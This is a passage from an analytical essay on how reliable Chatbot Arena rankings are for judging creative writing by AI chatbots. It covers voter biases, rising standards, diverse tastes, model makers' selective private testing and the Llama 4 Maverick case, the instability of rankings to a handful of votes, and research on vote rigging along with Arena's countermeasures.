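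LMSYS acknowledged part of this problem, writing that the choice of what to adjust for is "to some extent up to our interpretation" and that longer answers may also be better in substance. It gave the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more reliable. It hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting. Researchers can easily do this with a recipe by showing half of the voters a version with headings and half a version without. Testing length in a story is harder because doubling the length would also change the story itself.

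Style control also misses most of what people usually mean by writing style. It counts tokens, headings, lists and bold phrases. Stories and poems seldom contain the last three, so for fiction it mainly adjusts for length. If a pile of similes or a sentimental last line wins over a hurried voter, that effect remains in the score. Researchers could add more features, such as the number of similes, but good writers use similes too, and each new feature would risk removing more of the credit that good writing earns.

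The right adjustment can also vary with the kind of request. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected voters differently in its search arena, where chatbots look things up on the web, and made the unadjusted ranking the default there. It still uses style control elsewhere, but it has come to view style more favourably. When Arena introduced its factual ranking, it wrote that rewarding style was not incorrect, since prose and formatting matter in communication. It was more concerned that an attractive style could hide errors, which it now tries to measure directly.

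For creative writing, neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted score is simply correct. If a model ranks high on both, length alone doesn't explain its rank. When a model falls sharply after the adjustment, someone has to read its stories to find out whether their length makes them richer.

### The left-hand answer and the familiar maker

Voters can also favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its text. Arena reported in May 2026 that, in the battles it inserts into ordinary chats, voters tend to favour the left-hand answer and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

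A preference for the left-hand answer has limited effect if each model appears equally often on both sides. Suppose two models are equally good but the answer on the left wins 55% of the time. With 50 battles on each side, each model wins half. If one is on the left in 60 of 100 battles, it wins 51 (33 on the left and 18 on the right). The advantage is small, but it could matter between models only a few points apart. The bias also makes unequal models look slightly closer than they are, because it sometimes gives the weaker one a vote it would otherwise have lost.

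The advantage for models from the same maker is harder to interpret. A visitor might write two chapters of a story with one of Google's models, after which Arena offers two versions of the third. Another Google model may match the existing voice better. If the visitor chooses it for that reason, the vote reflects consistency, which is a virtue in a third chapter. But the vote is weak evidence of how well the model would write a story of its own, which is what most people would take a general ranking to measure.

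Arena sometimes inserts a battle into a conversation that a user is already having with a model. In these battles, voters tend to favour the answer on the left, and their votes are also affected by which answer comes from the model they were already talking to. Arena corrects for both effects with extra terms in the regression for its text, search, document and vision arenas (the vision arena is for prompts that include images). Its announcement gave no figures for the size of either effect and covered only the inserted battles, so it doesn't show whether voters in ordinary battles also favour the left. Scale AI's battles also interrupt a conversation, and it too includes a term for the model the user was already talking to.

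### Rising standards

Voters can also change over time. Chen and colleagues studied votes on unchanged models and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share of votes that picked a winner fell by 1.62 points a month while ties hardly changed, so people who would once have picked a winner were rejecting both answers.

The share rose by 1.30 points a month even among easy English requests without any follow-up, which the researchers examined separately to test whether harder prompts explained the trend. It also rose in each of the seven most common languages. The rise was similar for models whose files anyone can download and for dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that it didn't come from companies quietly changing how they ran supposedly fixed models. Changes to the website don't explain the rise either, because the share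 kept rising between those changes.

The remaining explanation is that voters became harder to please. When the same voter judged the same pair of models over time, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 2.30 points a month. Newcomers were also stricter from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. They had probably grown used to better chatbots elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one battle did not make voters harsher in the next, which suggests standards rise gradually with experience.

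The study can't show whether voters began to demand better answers or noticed more flaws in the same ones. Its data contain no text, so they also can't show whether voters had grown tired of particular habits in chatbot prose. The data end in August 2024, so standards may have risen faster or slower since then.

In 2024, voters' absolute verdicts ("both are bad") changed much more than their relative ones (A or B). The share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged model pairs rose by about 14 points over seven and a half months, while the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner stayed flat, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way. That share had fallen during 2023, when there were far fewer votes and only a small set of early models, so the evidence for stability applies only to 2024.

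Of eighteen unchanged models with enough votes to study separately, seventeen appeared to be getting worse, so anyone who uses absolute verdicts needs to know when people gave them. Chen and colleagues showed that a platform can correct for this drift by keeping some old models in use. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that from the model's results, which cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

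Relative verdicts need no such correction, but rising standards can still affect Arena scores because the ranking code counts "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two-thirds of the decisive votes. If 64 of 100 votes are decisive, it leads by about 75 points. If voters become stricter and only 50 votes are decisive, its lead shrinks to 58 points, although neither model has changed and the stronger one still wins two-thirds of the decisive votes.

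Stable relative verdicts also don't mean that voters are choosing the better answer. Chen and colleagues identified the stronger model in each pair by its Bradley–Terry rating, which is calculated from the votes themselves, so a constant preference for longer answers would keep that model's share as steady as consistently good judgement would.

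## Can one ranking represent voters who disagree?

A Bradley–Terry score describes the average of everyone's votes, which can hide a group with different preferences. Suppose 90% of voters choose model X's ghost stories over model Y's 60% of the time. The other 10% choose Y's 85% of the time, perhaps because they dislike gore and X uses a lot of it. If 1,000 people vote once each, X gets 540 votes from the majority and 15 from the minority. That is 55.5% of the votes, which puts X's score about 38 points ahead.

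That score would be the same if all 1,000 voters leaned slightly towards X, so it can't reveal the second group. The 445 votes for Y don't reveal it either, because 360 of them come from the majority. Collecting more votes would only make the estimate of the 38-point lead more precise. Scored separately, the majority's votes would put X 70 points ahead, and the minority's would put Y 301 points ahead. If each group used its own favourite model instead of everyone using X, voters would get the story they preferred 62.5% of the time, up from 55.5%. For the minority, the figure would rise from 15% to 85%.

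### How far voters differ

Studies of fiction have found distinct groups of readers, and Arena's votes suggest that tastes in chatbot answers vary too. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 115,396 votes on English prompts from 2024 and 2025. Their statistical model estimates how much voters differ in the weight they give to accuracy, length, tables, emoji and other features. A voter with average tastes would choose an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one 54% of the time, but 42% of voters would prefer the answer without the table. The average voter slightly likes emoji, but 46% dislike them. Voters agree more about length, with only 9% preferring shorter answers.

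The researchers then simulated 1,000 voters with these tastes and scored ten models' answers to 4,916 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best choice for the average voter, but a different model was best for 53% of voters. Giving each voter their own best model was modestly better than giving everyone Gemini. It won 55% of comparisons, which implies about 59% among voters whose best model wasn't Gemini.

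These estimates may overstate lasting differences between people, because the analysis treats every vote as if a different person had cast it. Someone who wants a table on Monday and plain prose on Tuesday looks the same as two people with opposite tastes. Telling these cases apart requires many votes from the same person.

### A ranking for each voter

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) used the conversations that LMSYS released from Arena's first three months to rank the site's 20 models separately for each of the 115 voters with at least 25 votes. The researchers compared each personal ranking with the overall one by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.04 for Bradley–Terry rankings and 0.43 for Elo rankings. They concluded that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing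 a model.

The votes are too few to support that conclusion. The 115 voters each submitted an average of 59 different prompts, so a typical model appeared in only about six of a voter's battles. For someone with 25 votes, it appeared in two or three. The 20 models also form 190 pairs, and a given voter never saw most of them.

A rough calculation shows how much disagreement such small samples could create on their own. Suppose all 115 voters had exactly the same taste, and the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points. The standard error of a score is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of battles, if the opponents are evenly matched. Six battles therefore give an error of about 142 points, and the expected correlation between measured and true scores is

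100 / √(100² + 142²) = 0.58

For a voter with 25 votes, the error is about 220 points and the correlation is 0.41. Voters with identical tastes could therefore produce personal rankings that match the overall ranking about as poorly as the Elo rankings did. But this result depends on the spread of true scores. If their standard deviation were 150 points, the two correlations would be 0.73 and 0.56, and a figure of 0.43 would suggest some real differences in taste.

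Neither sampling noise of this kind nor differences in taste can easily explain the Bradley–Terry figure of 0.04. For noise to explain it, the true scores would need a standard deviation below 10 points, which is implausible for a pool that ranged from GPT-4 to small early open models. Differences in taste should also have shown up in the Elo rankings, which used the same votes. Each voter's Elo ratings start at the same value for every model and change only with that voter's votes. Smoothing would therefore pull the models towards equality, not towards the crowd's preferences as Gârbacea and colleagues suggest. The agreement with the crowd's order has to come from the votes themselves.

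A more likely cause is that Bradley–Terry fits become unstable with so little data. If a model has won all three of its battles, it has no best-fitting finite score, because a higher score always makes those wins more probable. The fit also can't compare two sets of models if no battle connects them. It is unclear whether these problems account for the whole drop from 0.43 to 0.04.

The researchers tested whether the average correlation differed from zero. A better test would simulate each voter's battles from the overall scores, fit personal rankings to the simulated votes and check whether the real correlations were lower than the simulated ones. The researchers also predicted personal rankings from the topics and style of each voter's prompts. Their error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley–Terry than if they had always guessed the average ranking, but they measured this on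 only 18 voters, after choosing the network designs that worked best on the same 18.

Some votes may express hardly any taste. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that more than 1,000 prompts in a 2025 set of Arena votes were only a greeting, such as "hi there". The answers were often nearly the same, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time. One such vote can greatly affect a personal ranking based on six battles per model.

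### Who finds a favourite near the top

Even without knowing any individual's taste, a ranking could try to put something each large group likes near the top. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows why a Bradley–Terry ranking may not do this. If 60% of users rank six models, *a* to *f*, in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse, every model beats each later one by 60 to 40, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is alphabetical. Its top three include the majority's favourite but are the three models the other 40% like least.

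The researchers construct a second population with the same 60–40 result for every pair, but in which everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*, so the same top three now suits everybody. Bradley–Terry can't distinguish the two populations because it uses only the results for each pair, not which votes came from the same person.

The researchers describe what went wrong in the first population using a property called local stability, which comes from the theory of electing committees. A list of the top *k* models is locally stable unless more than 1/*k* of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. A top three of *a*, *b* and *c* is unstable because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer *f* to all of them. A top three of *a*, *b* and *f* is stable because nobody prefers an outside model to all three. A whole ranking is locally stable if its top one, top two, top three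 and so on all pass this test.

Bradley–Terry can fail the test because it lets the same majority influence every position in the ranking. The 60% who already have *a* also put *b* and *c* near the top, while the other 40% still have nothing they like there. Haghtalab and colleagues propose building the ranking in rounds instead. Each round adds models that suit users not yet satisfied by earlier choices, then sets aside those who are now satisfied.

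The experiment used simulated users because the method requires choosing which pairs each user sees, which is impossible with votes that Arena has already collected. It covered 20 leading models, and the users' preferences were scattered around the Bradley–Terry rankings for the 20 largest categories of Arena prompts. When preferences stayed close to the category's ranking, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and top five. With more scatter it failed only for the top five, and with a great deal of scatter it passed throughout. Rankings built in rounds passed in every case.

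The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. For a single list of *k* models, it allows about 16/*k* of users to prefer a model outside the list, so it guarantees nothing for lists of 16 models or fewer. The method also requires more comparisons from each user for longer lists. Most Arena voters would not provide them, since only 115 of the 13,383 in the LMSYS data cast 25 votes or more.

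Even perfect local stability protects only large groups. In the opening example, the 10% who preferred Y would not be guaranteed a place for Y until the list had 11 models. Local stability also changes what a rank means. In the six-model example, *f* would come third although 60% of users like it least, so readers could no longer assume that the third-place model is third best for the average person.

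### Why close relatives are easier to separate

Varied tastes can also distort the predicted odds between two models. Bradley–Terry's chained predictions follow from the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer. The economist Gérard Debreu objected a year later with the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. People compare the two recordings on the few details that differ, so the better one can win clearly. Choosing between either recording and a different piece depends more on taste.

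Related chatbots fit Debreu's description. Bakshi and colleagues excluded ties and estimated how much the score gap between two related models must be multiplied to match their head-to-head results, using unrelated models as the baseline. The multiplier was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. For example, the scores predicted that yi-large-preview would beat yi-large 55% of the time, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes.

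Related models also tied more often, in 44% of battles between versions compared with 35% between unrelated models. Counting ties as half-wins, as Arena does, reduces the three multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. The effect also appeared in a smaller set of votes from 2025, though with wider margins of error.

Differences in taste are one possible cause. Suppose half of voters like the chatty style of a company's models and half dislike it, but both halves prefer the company's new model to its old one 62% of the time. Against a plainer rival, voters who like the style choose the new model 88% of the time and the old one 82%, while the others choose them 27% and 18% of the time. Overall, the new model beats the rival 57.5% of the time and the old one 50%. These results imply that the new model beats the old one 57.5% of the time, not 62%. The estimate is too low because voters' opinions of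 the chatty style affect their votes against the rival but not their votes between two models that share the style.

The effect could also arise without any difference between voters if people notice details more easily when two answers are alike. The researchers found that pairs with more similar wording gave more decisive results, but couldn't separate the two explanations.

Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can't show whether a third option changes the odds between the other two. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with four language models as judges, choosing among two or three answers to 200 prompts. When the third answer came from a close relative of one of the first two models, rather than from an unrelated model, it took votes mainly from that relative, and the other model's odds of beating the relative rose by about 10%. Within individual prompts, the shift was smaller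 and was clear for only two of the four judges, so part of the overall shift may arise because related models do well on the same prompts.

The effect hardly matters to most leaderboard readers, since correcting for it moved the average model by about two points. It matters more to someone deciding whether a new version of a model is better than the old one. The researchers estimate that about 260 direct votes between the two versions would typically give the win rate to within three percentage points. If the votes instead compared the versions with other models, the estimated win rate would be about 2.5 percentage points off, however many votes there were.

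### The case for a common ranking

A single ranking can be useful even if its assumptions are false. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, found that neither Arena's votes nor the results of seven games and sports fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. They then predicted each Arena vote from the earlier ones and calculated the average penalty. Lower is better, and always guessing 50% scores 0.693. Elo, with one rating per model, scored 0.6607. More detailed systems did no better. One with several numbers per model scored 0.6611, and one that tracked every pair separately scored 0.6619.

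However, none of these systems used information about who was voting, so the result doesn't show that voters agree. In the opening example, a system that predicted X's exact win rate of 55.5% would have an average penalty of 0.687. Only information about each voter's group could lower that, to 0.648.

A single ranking is still the natural guide when nobody knows the user's tastes. A company choosing one model for thousands of customers needs to know what suits the average customer, and a single list is easy to read and check. It is a reasonable starting point for an individual, since the best model for the average voter was also the best for 47% of Fradkin and colleagues' simulated voters. But someone who tries the top model and dislikes its stories has no reason to think their judgement is wrong.

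### Rankings for groups, prompts and people

Arenas could instead publish more rankings. Arena already ranks models separately for different kinds of prompt, and SEAL Showdown does so for different kinds of user. Separate rankings help when the divisions match differences in taste. A ranking by age would not reveal the group that preferred Y if its members were spread evenly across ages. A narrower group won't necessarily agree either, since creative professionals also disagree with one another about writing.

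Model rankings vary with the topic of the prompt. Jung and colleagues sorted about 136,000 Arena battles into 53 topics and ranked the models by win rate in each. The correlation between the topic rankings and the overall ranking ranged from 0.60 for data processing and analysis to over 0.93 for topics such as home maintenance. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Programming made up about 30% of all prompts, so programmers' requests have a large influence on the overall ranking. The researchers built a tool that lets readers choose which topics to include and how much weight to give each, and tried it with ten people.

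*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) extends this idea to a separate ranking for every prompt. It describes a language model that reads a prompt and predicts each chatbot's Bradley–Terry score on it. Averaging these predictions over a person's prompts gives a ranking for that person. The researchers also used the predictions to send each prompt to the most promising chatbot. When they entered this system in Arena in January 2025, it came first, 25 points above the previous leader, which corresponds to winning about 54% of battles between the two.

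A separate ranking for each kind of prompt reflects what a person asks for, but not what they like. Two people who request a ghost story get the same recommendation, even if one wants gore and the other hates it. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a system that tries to pick the best of ten models' answers. Its choice beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer 54% of the time when it used only the average voter's taste for each kind of prompt, and 65% of the time when it also used the individual voter's tastes.

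Each voter's tastes are hard to learn. According to *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025), a stable personal ranking would require each person to compare dozens of models on hundreds of prompts. The paper describes a system that instead lets people state their criteria, which an automated judge then uses to rank the models.

Fradkin and colleagues propose learning a person's weights for features such as length and tables, rather than a separate score for every model. Each vote then provides information about all the models, and other voters' tastes can be used as a starting point. In their simulation, 40 votes closed 58% of the gap between knowing only the prompt and also knowing the voter's tastes. The method assumes that tastes stay the same across prompts, which they can't confirm with their data.

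Users can also tell a chatbot what they like. In another simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro received up to four instructions based on a voter's tastes, such as to be concise or to use tables. Its answers then beat its usual ones 68% of the time, about as good a result as choosing among ten models. However, the same statistical model both described the tastes and judged the answers, and 42% of the gain came from adding links, whether or not they worked. Results for features like tables and links are weak evidence of whether a chatbot can adopt a different narrative voice, though a request for less gore may be easy to follow.

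### Small sets of models

Publishing a few rankings that together suit most people would avoid the need for hundreds. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, looked for such a set using about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models. They fitted 389 rankings to different groups of votes, mostly defined by language and type of task, and searched for a few that together covered most votes. They counted a vote as covered if at least one ranking in the set gave its winner a high enough probability of winning. Five rankings covered more than 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking alone.

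That result is less impressive than it looks. A random ranking with very large gaps between models would confidently predict every battle and be right half the time. The chance that at least one of five such rankings is right about a given vote is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%. Some groups had as few as 50 votes for 52 models, which tends to produce these large gaps. The researchers also measured coverage on the same votes they had used to fit the rankings.

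They present two other findings as evidence against a common ranking. First, about 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that another vote on the same pair went the other way. But 72% would also cancel out if every voter had the same taste and preferred one model by 64 to 36. Second, they say a 50-point lead means a win rate of only 53%, but on Arena's scale it means 57%.

Moondra and colleagues also used their rankings to choose sets of models. Six models chosen by one of their methods covered 39% of votes, compared with 21% for the top six in the overall ranking. Each voter had compared only two models, so the researchers had to infer that person's opinion of the other 50 from the rankings that best predicted the vote. A stronger test would choose six models using one set of votes, then ask new voters to try both those six and the overall top six to see which set more often included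 a model they liked.

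## How can model makers and voters distort the ranking?

A high place on Arena is good advertising, so model makers have a reason to raise their scores by means other than building better models. They can choose which version of a model to publish, and they can train on Arena's data. Voters can be careless or dishonest, and near the top of the ranking a handful of votes may change the order.

### Choosing the best of ten

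Makers often test models on Arena before releasing them. In an early case recorded on Willison's AI blog (2025), a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on the site in April 2024 without a named maker. About a week later, an error message showed that it came from OpenAI.

Such tests give a maker useful feedback, but a maker that tests several variants and publishes only the best one will tend to get an inflated score. This happens even if the variants are equally good, because the highest score usually goes to a variant that was lucky with its voters.

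The size of the effect depends on the measurement error. In early September 2026, a leading model with 27,189 votes had a margin of error of 5 points either way, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so 1,000 votes, Arena's minimum, would give a margin of about 26 points and a standard error of about 13. Suppose a maker tests ten equally good variants with 1,000 votes each. The highest of ten such measurements is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true score:

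1.54 × 13.3 ≈ 20 points

If all ten variants have a true score of 1,490, the maker can expect to publish a score of about 1,510. The chance that all ten score below their true strength is 1 in 1,024. IT之家 reported that in the overall ranking of 22 November, a score of 1,490 tied for 18th place and 1,503 ranked seventh. Luck alone could therefore lift the model into the top seven.

Each extra variant tested adds less to the bias than the one before. The best of 50 variants scores on average 2.25 standard errors too high, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten. More votes reduce the bias, because later voters have no reason to favour the lucky variant. If Arena adds 1,000 new votes to the first 1,000, the expected excess falls from 20 points to 10, and after 9,000 new votes it is about 2.

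### The dispute over private tests

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how makers used private tests. The researchers combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 makers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on Arena.

To find the private variants, the researchers collected 5,800 random battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 to Google and none to universities. Arena's ranking for prompts with images had another 16 from Meta. These counts are approximate because chatbots can be wrong about who made them. Other makers may also have tested more variants before their own releases.

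It is harder to establish how much the tests raised scores. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but published conflicting figures, about 100 points from ten variants in a summary and about 50 points from twenty in the main text. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depended on the researchers' assumption about how much the variants' scores would vary, not on data from Arena. The company's simulation gave a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 tests after 3,000 votes. The method used above gives about 17 points for that case, perhaps because Arena's margins of error have widened since.

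Larger gains are possible only if the variants really differ. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, Arena distinguishes gains from luck, which shrink as votes accumulate, from gains made by choosing a variant that voters prefer. Arena argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help makers find their best model.

That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't make the competition fair. A maker with 27 attempts can find the variant that best suits Arena's voters, while a rival with equally good models may submit only one. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one in this way. The variant that wins the most votes also may not be the best for other purposes.

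The researchers tested the effect on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a difference. That is correct, since the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But it also supports the researchers' point, because a maker who could publish the higher score would benefit from luck. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, which is harder to explain by chance.

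The two sides also disagreed about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues described private testing of many variants as an unstated policy that benefited a few large companies. LMArena answered that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any maker could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It wrote that larger companies submitted more models because they developed more, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025. But it also promised to state explicitly that makers could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear.

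Arena first responded by stressing that it published only the score of the model the maker released. Willison found this disappointing, because the researchers had complained that makers could discard their other scores without anyone seeing them.

### Unequal shares of battles and data

Arena also showed some makers' models much more often than others. According to Singh and colleagues, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI each appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a small startup. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

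LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, not about 9%. Most of this disagreement comes from different definitions of "open". The researchers' two groups add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said it deliberately showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Under its May 2025 rules, a top-ten model had three times the usual weight in the selection, and a new model had five times until it reached 3,000 votes (LMArena, 2025).

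Extra battles make a model's score more precise and give its maker more examples of what Arena's visitors ask. A company that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt sent to that model, whereas makers whose models ran on someone else's computers could request only a fifth of the data on their models. These prompts can help a maker prepare because some are repeated. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

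To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. All three copies received the same amount of training. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

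| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the academic score fell slightly, so the gain seems specific to the kind of prompt that Arena's visitors write. LMArena pointed out that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an automated judge, so it didn't show that human voters would respond in the same way. Singh and colleagues had chosen the test because its results correlate strongly with Arena's rankings (98.6%), but that correlation might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment therefore gives good reason to expect some advantage on Arena, but not a doubled win rate.

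A less visible inequality was that open models disappeared from the site more often than proprietary ones. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 89% of the open-source models, 87.8% of the open-weight ones and 80% of the proprietary ones. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through, while the mix of tasks was changing, altered the final order. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

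### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, but the version that had competed on Arena as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was a different model. In a statement quoted by Willison, Arena described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena wrote that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what Arena expected from model makers. It released the results of more than 2,000 battles, added the publicly available version to the site and announced stricter rules.

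This is a more serious problem than lucky selection. The best of ten equal variants has an inflated score, but customers still get the model that voters saw. The public could not download the version of Maverick that earned the score, so someone who chose Llama 4 for writing stories because of that score would have got a different model. The experimental version also dropped when Arena adjusted its scores for tone later that month, which suggests that voters liked it partly for its tone.

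### The rules in force now

Under Arena's policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, makers may still test multiple private variants, limited only by the site's capacity. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each variant unless the maker withdraws it, and then shares the results privately with the maker. It also shares conversation data to help makers improve their models. Because only publicly available models can appear in the ranking, the scores of discarded variants remain unpublished.

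If a maker releases a model it has tested privately, Arena labels the score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. In September, for instance, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked eighth with a preliminary score. The May 2025 policy was narrower, and LMArena used the label "provisional" only if more than ten models had been in private testing at the same time. But LMArena then required 2,000 new votes before it removed the label, while the current policy gives no number.

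At least 20% of battles must still be between two public models. Once Arena starts testing a public model, its maker cannot stop the test or prevent the score from appearing.

Arena has rules to prevent cases like Maverick when a model appears there up to two weeks before its general release. The maker must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test the public version. This is a real deterrent, but it works only if somebody notices the difference.

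Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each maker to a small number of variants at a time, such as three. Arena has adopted neither proposal, but it now keeps a public list of retired models, as they also recommended.

### How few votes can decide first place

Even without manipulation, first place can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues changed the leader in a public set of 57,477 Arena votes by removing two. In both votes, one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models had lost to a much weaker chatbot, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Without those losses, it moved from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4.

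The researchers repeated the search on other arenas, on professional basketball results and on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert judges:

| Data | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
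| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because of its expert judges and better questions. That is plausible, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and a clear gap between the top two would also make its ranking robust. The basketball rankings are sensitive to a few results even though nobody votes on who won a game, so such sensitivity is not a sign of poor judgement by voters. When two competitors are almost equal, a few results will always decide which comes first.

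Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to reversed and added votes. On the same Arena data, reversing three votes or adding nine changed the leader. When their search only removed votes, it needed five to change the leader, compared with two in the earlier study. In a web development arena, it needed 179, compared with 18. Both methods use shortcuts to find influential votes, so fewer votes than either study found may be enough.

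Readers who treat models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied are well protected against a few odd votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required a model to lead its neighbour with no overlap between their intervals, rather than simply overtake it, they needed about 13 times as many vote changes on average. In the Arena data, reversing one vote was enough to swap the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but it took twelve to put the lower one clearly ahead. Changing votes at random had hardly any effect on the order.

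Careless voting on a larger scale can still change the ranking. Huang and colleagues cite a case study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

### Deliberate false votes

Someone who wanted to promote a model would have to add votes rather than remove them. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. Earlier research suggested that gaining one place would take more than 10,000 attempts, mainly because any given model appears in only about 1% of battles. Min and colleagues found that a more efficient strategy could raise a model's rank with hundreds of false votes. In one longer simulation, Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, gained 15 places this way, compared with one place from about 27,000 ordinary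 votes.

The researchers worked on a copy of the data to avoid contaminating the real ranking, and they had warned Arena in September 2024. Their results show that rigging was feasible in their simulations, but not that anyone had done it. Singh and colleagues also couldn't determine whether anyone had rigged the ranking, because they lacked Arena's raw voting records. They noted that Arena tells makers when a private test begins and which codename it uses, which could make it easier for a maker to favour its own model.

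By May 2025 Arena automatically checked for bots, limited the number of daily votes from each network address, and delayed publication so that staff could deal with problems. It also planned optional user accounts. Since then it has begun to remove votes from people with anomalous voting patterns. These measures hinder false voting, though a determined group of real people would be harder to stop than a program.

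Arenas can also use the search for influential votes as a defence. Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest that when a ranking depends on very few votes, an arena could delay an update, report the result more cautiously or collect more votes on the models concerned. Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are and choosing prompts that separate models better. They suspect that differences between the best models mean less on subjective requests, such as those for poetry.

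### Why Creative Writing is more exposed

Luck affects scores more in categories with fewer votes. About a sixth of Arena's text votes concern creative writing, so a variant with 1,000 votes would have about 170 in that category. The standard error of its creative writing score would be about 33 points, compared with 13 for its overall score. A maker that tested ten equally good variants and released the one with the best creative writing score could expect to gain about 50 points by luck. After 2,000 new votes, about 330 of them on creative writing, about 17 of those points would remain if Arena counted the old and new votes together.

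If a model maker chose the variant with the best overall score, luck would still add about 20 points to its Creative Writing score on average, because a variant that was lucky overall was probably lucky in each category.

Each vote also carries more weight when a model has fewer of them. In March, the leader in Creative Writing had 1,144 votes in the category. For a model with that many, changing one loss to a win against an equal opponent adds about 0.6 points, so seven changes would overcome a four-point lead like the one in November. For a model with 27,189 votes, it would take nearly 160 changes.

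Large companies' share of battles should be similar for creative writing, since nothing in Arena's published rules suggests that it divides those battles among makers differently. But false votes may be harder to recognise there than in arithmetic, where repeated votes for wrong answers would soon look suspicious. Someone who repeatedly votes for the duller of two stories could honestly prefer it.

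## What could it mean for one piece of writing to be better than another?

Anyone who complains that voters chose the duller of two ghost stories is using a standard other than the vote. Philosophers and critics have proposed several standards, which differ on what counts as a mistake. Suppose a visitor to Arena asks for a 300-word ghost story. Answer A is 500 words long, with thick fog, a scream and a chase. Answer B is a quiet story of 300 words whose last line changes the meaning of its first. The visitor skims both and votes for A.

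### What readers in general prefer

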